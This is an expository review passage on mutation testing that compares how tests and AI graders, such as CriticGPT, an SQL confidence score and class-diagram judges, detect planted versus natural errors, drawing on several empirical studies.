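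The paper calls this the first confirmation of the general coupling effect, because the faults came from real changes made by programmers. But reversing some of those changes may have removed a feature instead of restoring a bug, and the researchers combined the reversals at random. The experiment shows that tests which catch two such faults separately usually catch them together, but not that a complex bug made by one programmer breaks down into simple faults that the tests would have caught.

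### Faults that cannot be separated

The theory makes an exception for faults that interact strongly, meaning that the program cannot be divided into two steps with one fault in each. The paper's example is a function that swaps two values:

```
x, y = y, x
```

If a programmer writes `x, y = x, y` instead of `x, y = y, x`, the function does nothing. The two versions differ in both letters after the equals sign. Changing only the first letter produces two copies of x, and changing only the second produces two copies of y. But no sequence of two steps, each containing one of these faults, leaves both values as they were.

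The interaction is harmless in this case because any test with two different values catches all three faulty versions. This is not guaranteed in general, because strongly interacting faults can cause failures on inputs that neither fault affects alone. Gopinath and colleagues therefore count such a combination as a new simple fault.

This makes the theory hard to refute with a single example. If a complex bug gets past tests that caught all its parts, a defender can reply that the parts interacted strongly and that the bug was really a simple fault the tests had missed. A tester cannot know that they have covered every simple fault in this sense. The theory's practical value therefore depends on how often strong interactions occur. As a rough measure, the researchers counted tests that failed only when two faults were combined, and found about one for every 24 pairs.

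Two changes can also form a bug when neither is a fault on its own. Suppose the late-fee function applies the £30 limit twice, once when calculating the fee and again just before returning it. Deleting either check alone doesn't change the fee, so each deletion is an equivalent mutant, but deleting both removes the limit. The 1 − 1/n calculation doesn't cover this case because it starts with a fault that some test already detects. If "failure" means a wrong final fee, the example also contradicts the paper's claim that separable faults can cause failures only on inputs where at least one of them causes a failure alone.

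### A bug with no line to change

Now suppose the library also has a rule that a book one day late costs nothing. The programmer never read this rule, so the function charges £2.

The three tests, with 2, 5 and 40 days, still check for the right fees and kill every mutant in the table except the equivalent one. But they miss the bug because none of them uses a book that is one day late. None of the mutants gives the tester a reason to add such a test, since the function has no line about the first day for an operator to change. The programmer left that line out, much as the reply to Mia left out Karim.

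Omissions were a known problem from the start. *Hints on Test Data Selection* lists missing actions and missing paths through the program among the forms that errors take. The theory of composite faults gives reasons to expect that tests which catch simple faults will also catch most combinations of them. Finding out whether programmers' actual bugs are such combinations requires running the tests on real bugs.

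## How well artificial bugs track real bugs

The history of an open-source project records each bug that programmers fixed and often the test they added to expose it. A researcher can undo a fix to bring the bug back, run the same tests on the bug and on mutants of the program, and compare what the tests catch. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, trace such comparisons to a 1996 study of 12 bugs in a C program of about 1,000 lines. It found that the real bugs also produced 85 per cent of the wrong internal states that the mutants produced. Later studies use hundreds of bugs, and their results disagree more.

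### Equal detection rates in one program

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, examined whether tests catch the same share of artificial bugs, called mutants, as of real bugs. They used Space, a program of about 5,900 lines from the European Space Agency, and 38 real bugs corrected during its testing and use. They drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests each from a pool of 13,585. The median set caught 75 per cent of the mutants and 76 per cent of the real bugs.

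The two shares could differ much more for individual sets of tests. The share of mutants caught ranged from 65 to 82 per cent, and the share of real bugs from 53 to 97 per cent. Just and colleagues report that Namin and Kakarla repeated the work on Space with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between the two shares. The averages can still match if most sets catch about three quarters of each, even when the sets that catch more mutants do not catch more real bugs. The Space results therefore support equal rates on average, but they give little reason to rank sets of tests by the share of mutants they catch.

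Andrews and colleagues also tested seven small programs with bugs that ten people had planted by hand and tried to make realistic. Depending on the program, the average test set caught 90 to 99 per cent of the mutants but only 63 to 93 per cent of the hand-planted bugs. Since mutants had matched real bugs in Space, Andrews and colleagues concluded that the hand-planted bugs were harder to detect than real ones.

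The planted bugs were harder to catch partly because of how they were selected, so the result doesn't show that people naturally plant hard bugs. The researchers who assembled the collection discarded about 38 per cent of the suggested bugs because too many tests caught them, and another 18 per cent because they were too hard to catch. The seven programs also had no real bugs for comparison, so some of the difference between planted and real bugs may come from the programs. Still, anyone who plants flaws in moral arguments and then discards the ones that most graders catch would make the remaining set harder in the same way.

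### How often real bugs are coupled to mutants

Just and colleagues tested coupling in a 2014 study. They started with 1,179 changes that programmers had marked as bug fixes in five Java programs, and kept the 357 bugs they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated changes. They made about 230,000 mutants. Their collection of bugs, Defects4J, became the standard for later studies.

For each real bug, the study compared two sets of tests that differed only in the test that exposes the bug. If the set with that test detected at least one mutant (a version of the program with an artificial bug) that the other set missed, the real bug was counted as coupled to mutants, because a tester trying to detect that mutant might have written the missing test and found the real bug. The study found that 73 per cent of the real bugs were coupled to mutants.

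But a new test can kill extra mutants just because it runs lines that no other test runs. Testers don't need mutants to find such lines, since ordinary tools report coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Just and colleagues therefore separated the pairs of test sets in which the new test raised coverage from those in which it didn't:

| | Coverage rose | Coverage stayed the same |
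|---|---|---|
| Pairs of test sets | 222 | 258 |
| Pairs in which the new test killed extra mutants | 209 (94%) | 153 (59%) |
| Average number of extra mutants killed | 28 | 2 |

The right-hand column is the better evidence for mutation testing. When coverage did not indicate that a test was missing, a surviving mutant did in about 60% of cases. The signal was usually weak, with an average of two extra mutants.

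The same study tested whether sets of tests that catch a real bug also have higher mutation scores, meaning that they catch a larger share of artificial bugs. Three tools generated 35,141 sets of tests, and for 194 of the real bugs, some sets caught the bug while others missed it. For 182 of these bugs, the sets that caught the bug had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the researchers counted only artificial bugs in code that both sets ran. The advantage was large in four of the five programs. A set that caught a bug outscored one that missed it roughly 66 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the program.

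### Bugs that no mutant matched

The remaining 95 bugs were not coupled to any mutant. Just and colleagues inspected each one and found three reasons.

For 25 bugs, a suitable mutation operator existed but was too weak. In one, a programmer had searched a name for its first dot instead of its last. Mutation tools replace some function calls with others, but they don't swap the calls for these two searches. In 6 others, the programmer had passed the right values to a function in the wrong order.

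The included operators did not cover 7 of the bugs, though suitable ones would be easy to imagine. For example, one programmer forgot to pass text through a function that makes it safe to display on a web page. An operator that removes such calls would reproduce the mistake.

For the other 63, the researchers could not think of a suitable operator. In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong and the programmers had to modify or rewrite it. In 7, the programmers had to delete extra code. Another program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and testing whether the result was zero. Computers round the product of two extremely small numbers to zero, so the check could report a zero when neither number was zero.

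Better operators could help with 32 of the 95 bugs. If they worked for all 32, the share of coupled bugs would rise from 73 to 82 per cent.

A replication with newer tools came close to that figure. Laurent, Gaffney and Ventresque (2022), in *Re-visiting the coupling between mutants and real faults*, found that 80.7 per cent of 337 bugs from 15 projects were coupled to at least one mutant, though fewer than 4 per cent of each operator's mutants were coupled to a bug. The uncoupled bugs usually had small fixes and were mostly in code that the operators had changed, so neither a bug's small size nor the presence of mutants in the same code guarantees coupling.

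Gay and Salahirad graded coupling on a scale based on how many tests fail and why. Of their 144 bugs, 51 per cent had at least one strongly coupled mutant, and about 10 per cent of their 32,002 mutants were strongly coupled. So the share of real bugs that mutants cover depends a good deal on how strictly researchers define coupling.

All these figures may be too high for bugs of omission. Just and colleagues made their mutants from the fixed version of each program, which a tester who is still looking for the bug doesn't have. As Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023) explain in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*, a researcher can reproduce a bug caused by a forgotten condition by deleting the condition from the fixed version, but not from the faulty version, which doesn't contain that condition.

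A study of this kind would therefore count the library's missing first-day rule as a coupled bug, because deleting the rule from the fixed function reproduces the bug. Planting an omission in a moral argument has the same limitation, because a researcher can leave Karim out on purpose only if they know he belongs in the reply.

### The dispute over the number of tests

Just and colleagues controlled for coverage but not for the number of tests. A larger set of tests will usually kill more mutants and catch more bugs, so the two counts could rise together even if mutants had nothing in common with real bugs.

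Papadakis and colleagues examined this with 231 of the Java bugs and 68 bugs in C programs. For each bug, they drew 10,000 random test sets of various sizes and correlated each set's mutation score with whether it caught the bug. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75. When they compared only sets of the same size, the correlations fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20. On this evidence, mutants are a poor way to rank two test sets of the same size.

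Very high mutation scores were still useful. Among test sets of equal size, the tenth with the highest scores caught bugs more often than sets in general. The improvement averaged 11 per cent for the Java bugs and 46 per cent for the C bugs, counting only bugs where it was statistically significant. It was not significant for 40 per cent of the Java bugs. Papadakis and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which bug detection improved mainly at high mutation scores. If graders behave similarly, one that catches 60 per cent of planted flaws may be little better at catching natural flaws than one that catches 50 per cent.

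Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that this way of controlling for size is a mistake. Four of them had worked on the 2014 study. Their first objection is that programmers add tests for a purpose, such as trying out a new feature or killing a mutant, rather than picking a number of tests and drawing them at random. Adding tests may be how the set improves, and if so, holding their number fixed hides part of the benefit. The correlations alone can't show whether size is a rival explanation or part of the mechanism.

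Their second objection is mathematical. A mutation score can take many values, but a set of tests either catches a given bug or doesn't. The correlation between a continuous quantity and a yes-or-no outcome cannot reach 1. If a share p of the sets catch the bug and the scores follow a bell curve, the highest possible correlation is

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

where z is the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability p. If half of the sets catch the bug, the maximum is 0.80. If nine tenths do, it is 0.58, and as p approaches 1 it falls towards zero.

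For example, one of the Java bugs has a pool of 6,068 tests, 23 of which catch it. A random set with a tenth of the tests leaves out any particular test with probability 0.9, so it leaves out all 23 with probability 0.9²³, or about 0.09. About 91 per cent of such sets therefore catch the bug, and the correlation cannot exceed 0.56. With a fifth of the tests, more than 99 per cent of sets catch it, and the maximum correlation is about 0.22. Chen and colleagues calculate that when sets contain a tenth of the tests, the maximum is below 0.1 for 15 per cent of the 231 bugs, so even a perfect relationship would look weak for those bugs.

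This objection shows that a low correlation is poor evidence of a weak relationship, but not that the relationship is strong. Even at the most balanced of the 20 test-set sizes that Papadakis and colleagues used, more than a fifth of the bugs were caught by fewer than 10 or more than 90 per cent of sets. For the other bugs, the maximum possible correlation was at least 0.58, so this limit may not explain the whole drop in correlation. Comparing top-scoring sets with the rest doesn't rely on correlations, but it too leaves little room for improvement when nearly every set already catches the bug. The safest reading is that better mutation scores go with better bug detection, but that the amount varies widely between bugs and nobody has measured it well for sets of equal size.

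The same problem would arise with graders. A grader that raises twenty objections to every reply will probably catch more planted flaws and more natural ones than a grader that raises five. A correlation between the two detection rates could then reflect only how many objections each grader raises. But a careful grader may raise more objections because it has found more flaws, so comparing only graders that raise the same number could hide a real difference in skill.

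### Looking like a bug and behaving like one

Planted bugs might work better if they look more like real ones. Several tools learn from past bug fixes to imitate programmers' mistakes. Ojdanic and colleagues tested whether bugs that look alike also behave alike, meaning that the same tests catch them.

The late-fee function, which applies its £30 limit with the condition `fee > 30`, shows how the two can come apart. Suppose the programmer typed `fee > 300` by mistake. Here are that bug and three mutants, with the fees they return in pounds:

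| Version | 2 days late (should be £4) | 5 days late (should be £10) | 40 days late (should be £30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bug: `fee > 300` | 4 | 10 | 80 |
| Mutant 1: `fee > 3` | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Mutant 2: condition replaced with `False` | 4 | 10 | 80 |
| Mutant 3: `return fee` becomes `return 0` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mutant 1 looks most like the bug but shares no failing test with it, whereas Mutant 2 fails exactly the same test as the bug.

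To measure similarity of behaviour, Ojdanic and colleagues used the Ochiai coefficient. It divides the number of tests that catch both the bug and the mutant by the square root of the product of the numbers that catch each:

Ochiai = (tests that catch both) / √(tests that catch the bug × tests that catch the mutant)

Mutant 1 scores 0, because no test catches both it and the bug. Mutant 2 scores 1/√(1 × 1) = 1. Mutant 3 fails all three tests, including the one that catches the bug, so it scores 1/√(1 × 3), or about 0.58. The coefficient could also apply to graders. In the earlier example, four graders caught a planted equivocation, and sixteen, including those four, noticed that a reply left out Karim. The coefficient would be 4/√(4 × 16) = 0.5.

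Ojdanic and colleagues used four tools to make about 2.6 million artificial bugs, called mutants, and compared them with 592 real bugs. They measured similarity of appearance by counting the short runs of code that a mutant shared with the real bug, and similarity of behaviour with the Ochiai coefficient. The mutants that looked most like a real bug behaved hardly any more like it than other mutants did. Their average coefficient was 0.42, compared with 0.41 for mutants picked at random and 0.40 for those that looked least like the bug.

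A mutant shares most of its code with the real bug because both are slightly altered copies of the same program. Their average similarity in appearance was about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study therefore compares mutants that look very much like the real bug with others that look only a little less like it, and provides no evidence about planted bugs that look nothing like real ones.

One of the four tools, DeepMutation, had learned from about 787,000 past bug fixes. It produced a mutant that failed exactly the same tests as the real bug for only 10 per cent of the bugs. This was partly because it produced fewer mutants, but the other tools still matched between 42 and 45 per cent when the researchers limited them to the same number. DeepMutation often changed so much code that almost any test would fail. On average, each of its mutants failed ten more tests than the other tools' mutants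 did. The researchers used an older trained version because they couldn't get the latest one to run, and the latest might have done better.

The study also explains why a mutant can be a good guide for writing tests but a poor way to grade them. Suppose ten tests catch a real bug, and only one test, which is among those ten, kills a certain mutant. Anyone who kills the mutant also catches the bug, so aiming for the mutant leads to a useful test. But a test set that includes any of the other nine tests but not this one catches the bug and gets no credit for it. The mutant is perfectly coupled to the bug, yet its Ochiai coefficient is only 1/√(10 × 1), or about 0.32.

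Ojdanic and colleagues looked at mutants for which more than 80 per cent of the tests that killed them also caught the real bug. The Ochiai coefficient, which measures how much the set of tests that kill a mutant overlaps with the set that catch the real bug, was above 0.8 for only 23 per cent of these mutants. So these mutants are usually caught by fewer tests than the real bug is.

### Mutants that language models write

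Language models can write mutants that no fixed rule would produce. In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of using them against older tools that apply fixed rules, including PIT and Major, on 851 real Java bugs. One method, LLMorpheus, hides a piece of code and prompts a model for faulty replacements. LLMut, the researchers' own method, gives the model six examples of real bugs and prompts it for similar changes.

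The study tests coupling, but it uses a looser definition than Just and colleagues did. It counts a mutant as coupled if at least one test that exposes the real bug also kills the mutant, even if many other tests kill it too. Here are the results for some of the methods, in per cent:

| Method | Bugs with at least one matching mutant | Coupled mutants | Mutants that only bug-exposing tests kill |
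|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | 40.1 | 23.5 | 11.9 |
| Major | 66.9 | 38.9 | 10.7 |
| LLMorpheus with GPT-4o | 68.5 | 51.7 | 11.4 |
| LLMorpheus with DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3 | 52.0 | 13.6 |
| LLMut with GPT-4o | 89.9 | 50.6 | 8.0 |
| LLMut with DeepSeek-V3 | 91.1 | 50.8 | 13.1 |

Language models are clearly better on the first two measures, but their advantage almost disappears in the last column, which adds up two of the study's finer categories. The mutants counted there are the most useful to a tester, because every test in the collection that kills one also catches the bug. They make up 13.6 per cent of the mutants from LLMorpheus with DeepSeek-V3 and 11.9 per cent of those from PIT, while LLMut with GPT-4o does worse than PIT.

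Mutants that fail some of the bug-exposing tests along with other tests account for about 27 of the 28.5 percentage points by which the coupling rate of LLMorpheus with DeepSeek-V3 exceeds PIT's. They make up 33.8 per cent of the mutants from LLMorpheus with DeepSeek-V3 and 6.9 per cent of PIT's. A tester can often kill such a mutant with a test that misses the real bug.

The models may also have seen some of the bugs during training, since those from Defects4J date from 2019 or earlier. Wang and colleagues therefore included 246 bugs from programming contests held between March and June 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. LLMut with GPT-4o matched 85 per cent of these and Major matched 56 per cent, so memory is unlikely to explain the models' whole advantage. But about a quarter of the mutants from LLMut with GPT-4o didn't compile, compared with 3 per cent of Major's.

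*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents SMART, a newer method meant to teach models to write coupled mutants directly. SMART trains a model on 13,760 mutants that were coupled to real bugs. For each piece of code to be mutated, it also searches 130,000 past bugs for similar cases and shows them to the model. In an evaluation on 1,991 bugs, 92.6 per cent of the tests that expose a real bug also killed at least one of SMART's mutants, compared with 57.9 per cent for LLMut.

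Some of this improvement probably comes from SMART producing more mutants. With the same small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, SMART produced 19,971 mutants for the Defects4J bugs and LLMut produced 7,623, so each test had more chances to kill one. The share of mutants that are coupled is less sensitive to quantity, and results on that measure were mixed. On the Defects4J bugs, about 38 to 43 per cent of SMART's mutants were coupled, depending on the model, compared with 48.6 per cent for LLMorpheus with GPT-4o.

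On the contest bugs, SMART's coupling rate was about 70 to 72 per cent, and LLMorpheus's was 56.1 per cent. Because contest programs are short and usually do one job, many changes to them will spoil the same answers as the real bug. In a large program, a planted bug can easily break something unrelated to the real one.

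## Detection of planted and natural errors compared

Software testers can easily compare planted and real bugs, because a program either passes a test or fails it. To compare planted and natural errors for graders, researchers must give the same grader both planted errors and errors that a language model made by itself, and they need a reliable way to recognise the second kind. The closest studies concern database queries, code, translations and diagrams, not moral arguments. Some compare detection rates, while others compare how several graders rank on planted errors with how they rank on natural ones.

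### Planted and natural errors in database answers

The most direct comparison of rates comes from *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026), which studied an assistant that answers questions about a database. A language model writes a database query in SQL, runs it and explains the result in plain English. A confidence score then determines whether the user sees the answer, sees it with a warning, or never sees it. The score combines fixed rules, such as whether every table in the query exists, with a second language model's assessment and a measure of whether five separate attempts at the question gave the same result.

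GPT-5.1 answered 1,534 database questions from BIRD, a public question set. Another model compared its answers with reference answers and marked 410 of 1,515 as wrong, excluding unclear cases. Filtering by the score withheld 43.7 per cent of these wrong answers.

The researchers then took answers marked as right and planted eight kinds of error in them, 60 of each. When an error changed the query, they ran the changed query and had the model rewrite its explanation to match, so the text wouldn't contradict the new result. Four of the kinds were ones that the fixed rules look for, such as a table that doesn't exist, and the score withheld all 240 of those answers. Catching the other four kinds depends on the second model. These are the results, in per cent of 60 answers:

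| Planted error | Withheld before planting | Withheld after planting | Relevant check reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date off by a year | 42 | 90 | 83 |
| Wrong calculation, such as an average instead of a sum | 38 | 75 | 97 |
| Reversed question, such as the smallest instead of the largest | 33 | 75 | 63 |
| Part of the answer missing | 33 | 70 | 55 |

The score therefore withheld 70 to 90 per cent of the answers with these planted errors but only 43.7 per cent of those with natural ones. Neither figure is quite a detection rate, because the score also withheld many correct answers. The second model often objected to a stray remark in an answer, such as a claim that "super strength" appears frequently in the data when the query had counted it once. Such a remark is a fault, but it is weak evidence of whether the answer to the question is right.

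The headline figures understate how much better the score responded to planted errors than to natural ones. A fairer measure is how much more often the score withholds wrong answers than right ones. For the four kinds in the table, planting an error raised the share withheld by 41 points, from 37 to 78 per cent. Among the model's natural answers, the score withheld 43.7 per cent of the wrong ones and 35.7 per cent of the right ones, a difference of only 8 points. The difference was about 6 points on a second run of BIRD and on another set of questions, Spider.

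They can also mislead someone choosing between scores. A simpler score based only on agreement between the five attempts withheld fewer of the wrong answers, 32.9 per cent, but only 6.3 per cent of the right ones.

### What could explain the gap

The planted and natural figures come from the same score, thresholds and answering model. The mix of errors differs, since the researchers planted equal numbers of each kind and a model makes some kinds more often than others. But the mix can't explain the whole gap, because the score withheld at least 70 per cent of every planted kind, and no reweighting of the eight kinds could bring the planted rate below that. The remaining 26 points or so, between 70 per cent and the natural rate, must have a different cause. Natural errors may be harder to catch than planted errors of the same kind, or they may belong to kinds that nobody planted.

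Labelling mistakes could also play a part. When the researchers relabelled the answers with a rebuilt version of the labelling prompt, 114 answers changed from wrong to right. If all 114 were right, and the score withheld them at the same rate as other right answers, it would have withheld about 47 per cent of the remaining wrong answers, still far below 70 per cent.

Venkat and Anjali describe a natural error from a trial of the system on a government organisation's chemical records. A user asked how many pounds of water the organisation used each year. The model read the tables of stored goods and reported the weight of products that contain water, but the user wanted the weight of the water in the products that staff had handed out. The tables existed, the numbers came from the database, and the model made the same choice on repeated attempts. The mistake became clear only when an expert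 at the organisation explained what "usage" meant there. A grader has the same difficulty with the reply that forgets Karim, because nothing in the text looks wrong.

The experiment also does not show how often the score withheld an answer for the right reason. It withheld 70 per cent of the incomplete answers, but the completeness check reacted to only 55 per cent of them, so some were withheld by luck. The second model detected 58 of the 60 wrong calculations, yet 11 of those 58 answers still reached the user without a warning. Nobody sorted the natural errors by kind, so no comparable figures exist for them.

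The researchers conclude that planting errors "overstates real-world detection" and that anyone who reports a detection rate for planted errors should also report the rate for natural ones. This conclusion goes against their commercial interest, since they founded the company that makes the system.

### Natural bugs that someone has already found

An older study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), found a difference in the opposite direction. It tested CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT, on two sets of bugs. Contractors had planted the first set in ChatGPT's answers. The second set was ChatGPT's own bugs, taken from answers that a human rater had already scored low, with a clear explanation of the problem.

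The planted bugs were harder for people to catch than the natural ones and, on average, more severe. The contractors who looked for them took care, spending about fifty minutes on each answer, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

ChatGPT's natural bugs may not be as easy to find as the second set suggests, because a natural bug entered that set only if a person had already found it, and people find easy bugs more often than hard ones. Suppose ChatGPT makes 100 bugs, 50 easy and 50 hard, and any given reader finds each easy bug 80 per cent of the time and each hard bug 20 per cent of the time. The first reader finds 40 easy bugs and 10 hard ones, and these 50 become the test set. A second, equally skilled reader then finds 32 of the easy bugs and 2 of the hard ones, which is 68 per cent of the test set, but would have found only 50 per cent of all 100 bugs.

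In general, let d be the chance that a reader finds a particular flaw, and let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of d across all the flaws. If the second reader has the same chances as the first but reads independently, the expected detection rate on the flaws that the first reader found is

E[d²] / E[d] = μ + σ²/μ

In the example, μ is 0.5 and σ² is 0.09, which gives 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68. The inflation disappears only if every flaw is equally easy to find. Flaws that nobody finds have a d of zero, so they lower the true rate but never enter the test set.

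OpenAI's data suggest that many natural flaws had escaped the first reader. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, most of them not about code, that one person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, someone reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6 per cent of the time. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and a confident critique might sway a reviewer. Still, a set of bugs that people had already caught would leave out most flaws of this sort.

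### Planted bugs chosen to be hard

The planted bugs were also filtered, but in favor of ones that were harder to detect. The contractors had access to a language-model critic while they planted bugs, and OpenAI asked them to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the planted bugs became noticeably subtler for both the critic and the researchers.

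A rule like this removes mostly easy bugs. If the critic finds an obvious bug 90 per cent of the time and a subtler one half the time, the probability that it misses the bug at least once in three attempts is about 27 per cent for the obvious bug (1 − 0.9³) and 88 per cent for the subtler one. If contractors plant 100 bugs of each sort and keep only those the critic misses at least once, about 27 obvious bugs and 88 subtle ones remain, and the critic's average detection rate falls from 70 to 59 per cent. The makers of the hand-planted software bugs that Andrews and colleagues used in 2005 had also discarded many that were too easy.

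The rule could also make comparisons between critics unfair. Bugs that contractors kept because one critic missed them will be especially hard for that critic. During data collection, OpenAI twice replaced the critic that contractors had to fool. As a result, much of the training data was especially hard for ChatGPT and much of it for an early CriticGPT.

These two filters help explain why the code study and the database study had opposite results. In the code study, the planted bugs were selected for difficulty, and the natural ones were selected because someone had noticed them. In the database study, a reference answer determined which natural answers were wrong, so an error counted even if no reader would have spotted it. Moral arguments have no such reference answer. If people collect natural moral flaws by reading replies and noting what they find, the collection will over-represent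 noticeable flaws, and a grader will score better on it than it would on all the flaws in those replies.

### Training a grader on planted bugs

Most of CriticGPT's training data came from code with planted bugs. Contractors rated several critiques of the same code, and the training rewarded critiques like the ones they preferred. After this training, CriticGPT missed planted bugs much less often than ChatGPT did when OpenAI prompted it to act as a critic.

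The result on natural bugs depended on the version of CriticGPT. The basic version could be less thorough than ChatGPT, meaning its critiques more often left out a clear and severe problem. McAleese and colleagues report that it had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A developer who trained a grader of moral arguments mostly on planted fallacies might likewise end up with one that rarely points out when an argument leaves out a flatmate.

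Training on planted bugs helped somewhat with natural ones. ChatGPT had much more training than CriticGPT, and when the researchers compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount, CriticGPT was better on natural bugs as well. They also restored CriticGPT's thoroughness with a search procedure that generates many critiques and favours those that comment on more passages. With this search, CriticGPT was more thorough than ChatGPT on both planted and natural bugs.

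Throughout the project, critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a bug but also more likely to include a trivial or imaginary one. The detection rate for either planted or natural errors therefore partly reflects how many claims a critic makes.

### Detection without a list of natural errors

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested graders on faults planted in records of what AI agents did on clinical tasks. A majority vote of language-model graders caught 87 per cent of the planted faults, and a rule-based checker caught 71 per cent. The rule-based checker also flagged nine of 587 unaltered records that the benchmark's own grader had accepted. In all nine, the agent had correctly ordered nothing but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify this. Nobody knows how many of the 587 records contained a fault, so the nine flags cannot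 be turned into a detection rate for natural errors.

*HalluPeer* (2026) trained a model to detect false statements in peer reviews, using only planted ones. The model then caught all 20 genuine false statements that a manual search had found in 1,161 real reviews. With so few errors, the true detection rate remains uncertain, because a model that catches 86 per cent of such errors would still catch all 20 about one time in twenty. The sample also included only errors that human readers could find. The model's false alarm rate was 22.1 per cent. If that is a share of the reviews without false statements, the model raised roughly 250 false alarms while catching the 20 errors.

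*HalluGen* (2025) studies images instead of text, but it allows a cleaner comparison. Software that sharpens medical or other scans sometimes invents details, and the researchers trained a detector on invented details that they had planted. The detector's AUC is the chance that it gives a faulty image a higher suspicion score than a sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.91 on planted details that conflict with the original measurement, 0.77 on planted details that don't, and 0.73 on real output. As in the database study, a different mix of the same two types would not explain the real result, because it is lower than both planted results. But the sound images in the real test may also have been harder to recognise as sound.

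Natural errors seldom occur one at a time. *OptArgus* (2026) describes a detector for mistakes in the mathematical models that language models write to solve planning and scheduling problems. Its researchers planted one error in each artificial item. A natural item could contain several interacting errors, and experts found it hard to agree on each error's subtype. The researchers therefore relied on expert labels for whole items in the set of 6,292 natural items. A grader can get credit on such a set without identifying any particular error.

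*Mycelium* (2026), a review of tests for detecting false statements, describes "semi-natural" sets, a middle way between planting errors and waiting for them. Researchers collect errors that a model really made, but under conditions chosen to make errors more likely. For a dilemma like Mia's, they might write a long question that mentions Karim only once, near the beginning, and collect the replies that leave him out. The resulting set will contain too many errors of whatever kind the conditions provoke.

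### Ranking metrics on damaged text

Other studies compare rankings instead of rates. Eigler and colleagues ranked 28 versions of seven automatic metrics, which score a text by comparing it with a reference text. Some count the words or letters the two texts share, and others are neural networks trained on human ratings.

A language model rewrote each reference text at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase (level 0) to severe invention (level 5). One ranking orders the metrics by how closely their scores tracked the damage, and a second orders them by how closely their scores on ordinary machine-written texts tracked human ratings. The meta-correlation measures how closely the two rankings agree.

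These are the numbers for some of the metrics on answers to questions in Czech, with the model Qwen 3 doing the damage:

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with planted damage |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| COMET-22 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| BLEU | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| BLEURT-base | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The two columns differ by 0.16 to 0.35, but these five metrics rank in the same order in both. Across all 28 versions, the meta-correlation was 0.96. It was about the same for Slovak and above 0.9 for several other combinations of language and damaging model.

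The method did much worse for translation. The meta-correlation was between 0.28 and 0.49 for English to Czech and between 0.27 and 0.51 for English to Icelandic. For summaries of news articles, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on which model degraded the summaries and how the researchers prompted it.

The study also reports Kendall's τ, which makes these numbers easier to interpret. If there are no ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order. For the Czech answers in the table, τ was 0.80, so the two rankings agreed on about 90 per cent of pairs. For translation from English to Czech, with Llama 3.3 used to damage the text, τ was 0.24 or 0.31, depending on the prompt, so the rankings agreed on 62 to 65 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

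Eigler and colleagues suggest that English-to-Czech translation systems are now so consistently good that their outputs are hard to tell apart. This doesn't explain the equally weak results for Icelandic, where they say the outputs vary more. The severity of the errors may also matter. If a translation system makes mostly small slips, a metric's ability to recognise severe invention is little evidence that it would notice them.

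The high meta-correlation for Czech to Ukrainian translation, 0.95, was partly due to a software fault. The software for ROUGE, a family of metrics, discarded most Cyrillic letters, so ROUGE came out badly in both rankings, which made them more alike. A few very bad graders can raise the correlation between planted and natural flaws in the same way. Suppose three good graders rank in exactly opposite orders on the two kinds of flaw, a correlation of −1. Adding three terrible graders that come fourth, fifth and sixth in both rankings raises the correlation to 0.77, even though the ranking on planted flaws is still wrong for the graders anyone would consider using.

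The 28 versions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they include four settings of each metric, and settings of the same metric tend to behave alike. The human ratings measure overall quality, so the study compares planted damage with how much people liked a text and doesn't show whether a metric caught any particular natural error.

### Six graders of class diagrams

*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) applied mutation testing to language models that grade class diagrams. A class diagram shows the main concepts in a planned piece of software and how they relate. For a library, it might have one box for books, another for members, and a line between them for borrowing. The grader compares the diagram with a written description of the system and lists the problems it finds. As with moral arguments, several diagrams can be acceptable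 for the same description.

The researchers made 547 mutants from 50 diagrams using 11 mutation operators, such as removing a class or adding one from an unrelated subject. The six graders were three language models, each used with a short prompt and a more detailed one. On average, the graders detected 82.4 per cent of the planted defects.

For the human comparison, the researchers gave the same six graders ten unaltered diagrams, and experts decided whether each of the 428 problems they reported was valid. This measures precision, the share of a grader's objections that are correct. Here are the results for each model and each prompt, in per cent:

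| | Planted defects detected | Reported problems that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (small version) | 73.4 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.6 | 35.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 87.1 | 63.7 |
| Short prompt | 77.7 | 26.9 |
| Detailed prompt | 87.0 | 48.6 |

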